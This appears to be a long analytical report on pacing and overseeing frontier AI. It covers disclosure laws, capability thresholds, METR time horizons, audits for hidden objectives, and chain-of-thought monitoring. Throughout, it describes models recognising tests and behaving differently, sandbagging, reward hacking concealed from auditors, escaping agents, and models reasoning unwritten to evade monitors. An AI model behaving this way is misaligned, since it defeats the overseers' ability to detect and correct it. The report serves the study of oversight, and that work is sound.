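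Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for pacing AI needs this kind of accounting, unless it shuts the chips down. A company that has promised to wait before using a new model internally could run it on unmonitored chips. Its staff could also do research with the version it sells to customers, or with a rival's model. A rule that requires approval for training runs fails if a company can train in an unmonitored data centre. Even a rule that only requires safeguards needs a way to stop companies that lack them, and a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips.

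The argument for requiring disclosure is strong when a company has a reason to break a limit, but weaker when it slows down on its own and doesn't need to convince anyone. A ban on only the largest training runs might also require less disclosure, because inspectors could look for very large clusters, which are hard to hide, without classifying every job on every chip.

Lifland answers that delaying training runs alone would achieve too little. Researchers would keep finding better methods, which would pile up until the company could use them all at once or someone stole them. Pacing therefore has to slow the research as well, and research can run on far fewer chips than a frontier training run. But Barnett's study of algorithms found that some important advances needed almost no compute, so even a complete account of the chips would not reveal them.

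Classifying the work may be harder than counting the chips, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, can make a model both safer and more useful. If a cap applies only to AI research, companies will want to call such work safety research, and auditors will need detailed rules and access to individual computing jobs. Disclosures also need to include totals, because percentages can mislead. A company that doubles its chips and still uses 15% of them for research has doubled its research compute.

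### Quarterly reports in a fast takeover

If AI research ran fifty times faster, as it does in *AI 2027*, the three months between reports would contain as much progress as 12.5 years at the old pace, and the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident would contain about two years' worth.

Disclosure would have to help before this point. Frequent compute reports could show a company moving its chips from customers to AI research, and rules on internal deployment could reveal how much of that research the AI was doing. Whistleblowers can raise concerns without waiting for the next quarterly report. These measures would only work if someone had decided in advance which signs call for action and had the power to act within days.

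### Nothing to report in a gradual takeover

If people lose control over years, there is more time to act on disclosures, but the laws require developers to disclose the wrong things. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A gradual takeover may involve no such incident. Every developer could truthfully report that its models had passed their tests while employers replaced their staff and governments came to depend on automated decisions.

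Detecting the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe would require different information, such as the share of income that goes to workers, how many public decisions officials still make themselves, and whether an institution could still function without its AI. Developers don't have most of it. Compute disclosures could show how much AI labour companies were selling, but not whose work it replaced. Governments would have to collect the rest from employers and public bodies.

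### Rivals outside the law

In a multipolar scenario, some of the most dangerous developers may be beyond a regulator's reach. California would struggle to investigate or fine a foreign company with no business in the state. SB 53 also excludes the lawful activity of the US government from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the military systems in Critch's flash war would not count.

A company that obeys a disclosure law could help its rivals, for example by revealing how it divides its chips among projects. SB 53 allows companies to remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. This protects the company but makes it harder for groups such as the Midas Project to check its claims. Confidential reports to a regulator would keep this information from rivals, but oversight then depends on the regulator's skill.

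Verified disclosures could slow a race that began from a mistaken fear. If two companies each wrongly suspect the other of using all its computing chips for AI research, an audit that both trust could let them hold back. If the suspicion is correct, the audit will confirm it and may speed up the race.

### Does information help without the power to act?

Supporters of transparency say it makes sense under any forecast, and both sides of the *Common Ground* essay endorsed it. But the information is useful only if someone can act on it. Arnold and Llerena accept this even while arguing for stronger reporting rules. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for failing to report a danger, but the law gives no official the power to make the developer stop.

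The events after the Hugging Face attack suggest that information can still create pressure for new powers. State legislators held a hearing within three weeks of OpenAI's disclosure. By late August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Newsom issued his order to the agencies about two months after the disclosure, and the state was still announcing next steps in November. That pace might be fast enough to respond to a takeover that lasts years, but not one that lasts weeks.

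Mandatory reporting also had little to do with the incident becoming known. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI chose to explain what had happened. If the agents had escaped without attacking another company, OpenAI might have been the only company to know, and California's law would probably not have required it to tell anyone.

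## Capability tests as early warning

Disclosure laws depend on developers noticing when their own models become dangerous. Developers check for this with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They can also make if-then commitments, promising that if a model shows a certain ability in these tests, they will put a certain safeguard in place before going any further.

### From a dangerous ability to a promised safeguard

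The developer names an ability that would make a catastrophe more likely, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators build tasks that stand in for it. They might write questions with biologists, or compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. They then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, by testing a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and giving it good tools and many attempts. If the result reaches a threshold the developer set earlier, the developer is committed to adding the safeguard tied to that threshold.

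Twenty companies have promised to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 that had appeared by December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Nine specify when the company would hold back a release, and eight specify when it would stop developing a model. Only seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities, and without that step a model can cross a threshold unnoticed.

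A threshold's value also depends on what it triggers. OpenAI's policy in that review had two levels. "High" required safeguards before release, and "Critical" also required them during development. Only the second rule helps against a model that is dangerous before release.

Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on one of the company's model reports, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. That lets the company consider evidence that no single test captures, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken a promise.

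### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

For a fast takeover, the most important threshold is the point where AI greatly speeds up its own development. Anthropic considers whether a model could replace its researchers and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed this threshold.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose two more precise thresholds, which came out of a workshop with 20 participants. A company crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, the company should fully understand how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power.

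AI agents would reach the second threshold when they could improve quickly, for example within a year, until they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, developers should be telling their governments promptly about new dangers and should be able to keep even well-resourced attackers from stealing their software.

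A company can use staff surveys and productivity records to estimate how close it is to the first threshold. The second threshold is much harder to test, because testing it directly would mean letting the process run. Clymer and colleagues call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, and they are unsure whether AI will ever cross the second.

METR's investigation inside Anthropic in October 2026 provides some evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can't check this well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration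 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, combines an AI agent's results on many tasks into one number that people can follow over time. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

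A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

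In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Evaluators can check the answers to those tasks, which they can't do for much of AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR therefore asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. But the best models improved at this too, going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

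### How much warning the numbers give

If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows from *h* hours to *H* hours in *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Nobody knows whether danger begins there, but an AI that could do a month's work unaided could do a large part of a research project. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, public models would get from 27 hours to 167 in 3.6 × log₂(167/27), or about 9.5 months. A company's internal model could get there sooner. If it were one doubling ahead, at 54 hours, it would reach 167 in less than six months.

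If a company tests every three months, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.8 between tests. To get enough notice, the company can use a safety margin by setting the trigger well below the level it fears. If it may have to wait three months for the next test, half a month for the results and three more months to put a safeguard in place, it needs 6.5 months' notice. The table shows what happens if progress speeds up, counting two weeks as half a month.

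| Doubling time | Growth between quarterly tests | Time from 27 to 167 hours | Trigger that gives 6.5 months' notice of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 9.5 months | 48 hours |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2.6 months | 1.8 hours |
| 2 weeks | 64 times | 1.3 months | About a minute |

A safety margin works at today's rate of progress. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the alarm would have to go off at tasks that take a person about a minute, which models could already do years ago. The company's models could also go from 27-hour tasks to well past 167-hour tasks between tests.

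Some safeguards need much more notice. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. Even at the current doubling time, a trigger would have to be set at a horizon of about 1.6 hours to give two years' notice of a 167-hour horizon, and GPT-5 passed the 1.6-hour mark in 2025. Companies need to start on slow safeguards without waiting for a test result.

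The starting figure is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would change the 9.5 months to as little as about 5 or as much as about 14.

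Tenfold increases in AI time horizons may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A steady doubling time in the past is therefore weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

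### Testing during training

A company can also test more often. Nine of the 12 policies in METR's review set out when tests take place, typically during training as well as before and after release. A company could, for example, test whenever its models have improved by a set amount, so that faster progress automatically brings more tests. The time a good test takes still limits how often a company can run one. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, because evaluators have to adapt the software around the model, repair broken tasks and check for cheating. Quick automated tests during training can fill the gaps, but they are more likely to miss what a model can do with better tools.

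Evaluators sometimes extend their conclusions to cover models slightly beyond the one they tested. When METR assessed GPT-5, it judged that both GPT-5 and further incremental development of similar models were unlikely to pose serious risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and escaping control. METR later found that this judgement covered a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. A developer can then continue for a while without fully assessing every version, as long as the next model is an incremental step.

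### Tests that models outgrow

A test can't measure improvement once models solve nearly all of it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for a model released two and a half months earlier was five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but warned that models could already solve nearly all the tasks. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although it comes from harder tasks and the two aren't directly comparable.

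Harder tests cost more because people have to take them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the new tasks would become too easy to measure the models' limits soon afterwards.

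Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, it will fail six attempts in a row about 53% of the time, and the evaluators may conclude that it can't do the task. A criminal who can run it hundreds of times will get it to succeed. A success is therefore much better evidence than a failure, which may only mean that the model needed another attempt or a better tool.

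Some tests are also dangerous to run. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which temporarily left the UK government without one of its own sources of warning. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most testing could resume around the start of October.

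### Models that recognise tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do if it tries, while alignment tests measure what it chooses to do, such as whether it lies or disables its monitoring when it has the chance. A model that detects it is being watched can affect the results of both, in different ways.

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its own models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that considers this possibility may not behave differently because of it. But if it does, most of its good behaviour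 in the test is weak evidence of how it acts elsewhere.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only 40 cases can reveal the problem, and there is a 67% chance that the model behaves well in all 40. Developers can make test environments more realistic, monitor models during training and real use, or examine their internal computation for signs that they suspect a test.

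Capability tests are less exposed, because recognising a test doesn't give a model a skill it lacks. But a model could hide a skill it has, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models could do this when prompted, but had no evidence as of December 2025 of models trying it spontaneously. The 96% figure suggests that a model with a reason to hide its abilities would often know when to do so, though it concerns alignment tests and doesn't show that models have begun to sandbag.

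### A judgement near Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the November conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

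Anthropic has therefore placed three increasingly capable models on the same side of the threshold. That may be correct, but the tests have not kept up well enough to show whether it is. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, before any of the three models came out. It recommends new tests, more trials with people, and independent risk assessments. Independent assessments matter because Anthropic currently judges the risk of its own product.

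*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against new weapons as well as known ones, although it had judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. The essay proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. These levels would turn a voluntary precaution into a commitment, and a company would have less to gain from arguing that its model was just below a threshold.

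### A fast takeover between two tests

Capability tests can warn of a fast takeover if progress stays continuous or the margins are very wide. The most useful warning would come before AI research speeds up, while models' time horizons still take months to double. Once they double in weeks, a model's horizon could double while METR was still measuring it.

Even if progress is continuous, capability tests may not give early warning if a model deliberately fails them, as it might before a treacherous turn. Early thresholds also help with this problem, because evaluators can test a model before it is capable of deceiving them consistently.

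Governments may also miss the warning. When Clymer and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, the UK and US government institutes tested models only before public release and had no way to track the models that companies used internally. The paper recommends that governments continuously evaluate these models and gain new legal powers to intervene quickly.

### A gradual takeover without a threshold

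If people lose influence over years, it is hard to say which test result should set off an alarm. Helping someone make a biological weapon is an unwanted side effect of a capable model, so a company can promise to prevent it and still sell the model. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the danger comes from AI that does people's jobs well and cheaply. Few companies would promise to stop when their AI can do this, because it is what they are selling.

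Capability tests can show which kinds of work AI is close to taking over, though high scores can mislead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its general capability index. Tests like this come closer than general indexes to measuring when an employer could replace someone. Whether employers do so also depends on prices, laws and competitors' actions, so no score can show exactly when people lose their bargaining power.

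Research on persuasion comes closest to testing AI's effect on society. AISI has run large-scale experiments on how conversational AI changes people's minds, and Google DeepMind's policy includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. Both concern a model's effect on the people who talk to it, so they would not show whether a government still needs its citizens' support once AI does most of the government's work.

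### Many systems, tested one at a time

Evaluators usually test one developer's model at a time, but in Critch's stories the harm comes from interactions among many systems. None of the 12 policies in METR's review lists such interactions among the dangers it covers. The attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of agents joined through a shared message board, showed that these interactions can be dangerous.

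A test for the flash war would have to connect two rival warning systems, feed one a false alarm and see whether the other escalates. A test for the production web would put many companies' agents into a simulated market and see whether they begin to trade mainly with one another. Researchers could build both tests, but the results would depend heavily on how well the simulations matched real armies and markets, and the flash war test would require rival states to share systems they normally keep secret.

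If-then commitments also bind only the companies that make them. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Neither model's developer is among the 12 companies in METR's review. Once anyone can download a model with a dangerous ability, another company can't keep that ability out of reach by restricting its own model. Testing the leading closed model can still give defenders a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

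## Interpretability as a hedge

A model that conceals its aims can pass tests of its behaviour. Interpretability researchers examine the computation inside the model for evidence that is harder to fake.

### Why evidence from inside could help in any scenario

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares looking for deception in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. A deceptive model can choose what it says, but disguising the computation that produces its answers seems much harder.

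Supporters see interpretability as a hedge because the evidence it provides should be useful whether misalignment is common or rare. Developers can find misalignment before it does damage if it is common, and have better grounds for continuing if it is rare. The evidence is also useful regardless of how fast a takeover would be, provided that researchers get it in time.

A developer needs some idea of how common deception is to judge whether an alarm from a test of a model's internals is probably right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the test raises an alarm for 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If half of all models are deceptive, a model that sets off the alarm has a 94% chance of being deceptive, and one that passes still has a 17% chance. If only one model in a hundred is deceptive, those chances fall to 14% and 0.2%. The test is informative in both cases, but an alarm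 is probably right in the first and probably false in the second.

### How the main methods work

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model may first identify the state as Texas, which the question doesn't name.

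A **linear probe** tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers collect activations from many questions, some about places in Texas and some not, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. For activations *x*, the probe computes *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1.5, which converts to an 82% probability of "Texas". Researchers then test the probe on new questions, but even a perfect score shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

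A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** can find concepts that nobody specified. It is needed because most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a huge dictionary of "features":

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is its strength, which is usually zero. Training reduces the rebuilding error while penalising the use of many features at once. For the Dallas question, the output might be a short list including "Texas" and "capital cities". People or another AI model label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. They can check a label by using it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. They can also measure how much of the activations the features fail to rebuild.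 Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

**Circuit tracing** shows how a model's features activate one another as it answers a single question. In Amodei's example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Researchers can check this explanation by replacing the Texas feature with one for California. If the explanation is right, the answer should change to Sacramento. If the model still answers "Austin", it must be reaching that answer another way.

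**Steering** changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction *v* to its activations *x*, giving *x* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Researchers often find *v* by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Adding a random direction of the same size is a good check, because any large disturbance may change what a model does.

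The remaining method is to read the **chain of thought**, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This text is an output, not the internal computation, but it is often the easiest evidence to understand. A second AI model usually reads it and flags anything suspicious. To check whether the text reflects how the model got its answer, researchers can edit the reasoning, for example by changing "Texas" to "California", and see whether the answer changes. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

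### Audits of models with hidden objectives

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden objective in a model. One team trained the model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. Amodei reports that some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools. Four teams were too few to measure how much those tools had helped, and the same people couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

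*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator that could repeat the exercise thousands of times. Each of its 56 models had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. There was one model for each combination of behaviour, two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. Each figure in the table comes from 16 attempts on each model.

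| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words forced into the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with internal tools than with chat alone. This weakens the case for interpretability as a hedge, because people most want internal evidence about the models that are best at hiding things.

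Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. One model secretly opposed AI regulation. In one version of that model, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the formats used in programming problems, but the investigator failed to work out that the model was faking solutions to pass tests. Honesty steering made some models claim faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

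*Pando* (2026) compares methods more directly. It controls whether models explain their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gives every method the same record of questions and answers. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model worked at least as well as any internal method. Internal methods, especially those that trace how much each input affects the output, helped when the explanations were missing or false.

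*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that auditors without internal tools did much better on models that stated their planted bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools therefore seem most useful against models that mislead people, as the hedge argument assumes. But AuditBench shows that a tool can provide useful evidence without helping an investigator find the truth.

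### Internal evidence in companies' safety reports

AI companies now use some of these methods on models they are about to release. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model had become better at recognising tests, and that the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic's researchers used steering to weaken that recognition. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

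This is probably the clearest practical success so far, because the internal method revealed a problem that the ordinary test missed. However, the 8% figure does not measure how the model behaves in real use, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and can also create misleading behaviour, as the false confessions in AuditBench show.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, the features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". By November 2026, an AI investigator with interpretability tools was reviewing each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits. A judge model then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the audited model had privately treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Claude Mythos 5.2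 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5.

The percentage shows how often this happened but not whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Without one, readers don't know how far to discount the model's good results.

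### Can interpretability be reliable?

Amodei wants a scan, like a medical MRI, that is highly likely to find lies, power-seeking and other faults in a model. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that the field would develop something like this scan within five to ten years, but he worried that very powerful AI would come first.

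Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, disagreed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He once believed interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks people hold outside tests to a strict standard while overlooking equally deep problems with internal ones. For example, sparse autoencoders leave errors, and finding evidence of deception is much easier than showing there is none, because researchers could always have missed it in the part of the model they don't understand.

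One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to, because they have different standards in mind. Nanda is considering superintelligence, and suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that found 80% of problems in today's models would meet Amodei's hope of detecting most problems but fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda also wants interpretability research to continue. Internal evidence may fail in different cases from behavioural tests, so it can catch some of what they miss. It could also help to control early powerful systems, even if it never works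 on superintelligence. But he would probably try reading a model's written reasoning first.

By December 2025 Neel Nanda's team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected detectors built from their features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team now chooses tasks with measurable results and, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends, tries the simplest methods first. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes".

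*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach rewards methods for improving a score rather than for producing understanding. A method that will be essential for future deceptive models could perform worse than simple prompting today and never get the years of work it needs. This is a drawback if deception becomes common only later, and *Pando* gives some reason to expect internal methods to become more valuable then. But without measurable tasks, researchers may not notice that a promising method has stopped making progress, which is what the DeepMind team believes happened with sparse autoencoders.

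### How readable written reasoning remains

In practice, a model's written reasoning has been the most useful source of evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" because changes in how developers build and train models could remove it.

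Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail if the model reasons without writing it down or controls what it writes. Models are quickly getting better at reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

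Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at this and considered it good news for monitoring. AISI's newer tests show that recent models are better at leaving out specified content, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models to leave the content out, so the tests don't show how often models do this without being told.

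OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links both changes to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training can do more without writing out their reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give them more control over their reasoning. OpenAI considers these measures imperfect but expects the chain of thought of more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a "looped transformer", which runs its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more work before writing each word.

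*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might deteriorate. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Written reasoning still helps with monitoring long tasks, because a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down intermediate steps. But that limit is rising, and a harmful plan may need much less thought than the task it interferes with.

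### Understanding that also makes models more capable

Understanding how a model works may help researchers build a better one. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several cases. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that beat the best existing results. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. The essay presents these cases to defend the field against critics who think it has produced nothing useful, but they are also evidence that interpretability could bring dangerous AI closer.

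Interpretability has probably had little effect on capabilities so far. The essay accepts that it isn't prominent among the advances behind recent AI progress. The effect could grow if the methods improve, and Amodei has promised to use them to give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Researchers can limit the risk by concentrating on tools that detect specific faults, because these tools are less likely to suggest a better design than a full account of how a model reasons.

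### When the tools have to keep up with new models

Evidence from inside a model could be especially valuable in a fast takeover because it might expose a treacherous turn before the system acts. But a probe for deception would find nothing in a system that hasn't planned anything yet. In Bostrom's example, an AI built to make its sponsor happy behaves well until it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. To anticipate a turn like this, researchers would have to identify the system's goal and work out what it could lead to.

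Interpretability researchers would have to work quickly if architectures changed often, because probes and sparse autoencoders are fitted to a particular model and a new architecture may need different methods. If researchers take three months to prepare their tools and a new architecture arrives every six months, they have working tools half the time. If one arrives every two months, each architecture is replaced before its tools are ready.

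AI could also speed up interpretability. Anthropic already uses AI to label features, and Nanda thinks automated researchers might do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability work before superintelligence arrives. He finds the results too hard to predict. Developers would also need a way to check the work of automated researchers that might be misaligned.

### When every model passes the scan

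In the gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even a perfect interpretability tool could find nothing wrong, because each system honestly does what its owner asks. Interpretability would help more in Christiano's version, in which automated police reduce reported crime without reducing crime. If researchers could see that a system was optimizing for fewer complaints instead of safety, officials might correct it before they came to depend on it.

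Good scans could also speed up a gradual takeover. Amodei points out that opacity keeps AI out of some high-stakes work, including mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation. If scans let companies provide one, they have less reason to keep people in those jobs. Someone who mainly fears deception would still welcome such scans, but someone who fears that people will lose their bargaining power would not.

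### Whether rivals would look inside their models

Developers have some reasons to use interpretability even without an agreement, since it helps them find faults and sell to customers who need explanations. Academics can also do much of the research without large amounts of computing power, so the methods can spread. But acting on a bad result takes time. Amodei's plan relies on export controls to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on making interpretability work. His version of the hedge depends on that lead, because he expects that if the United States and China reach powerful AI together, competition will make slowing down practically impossible.

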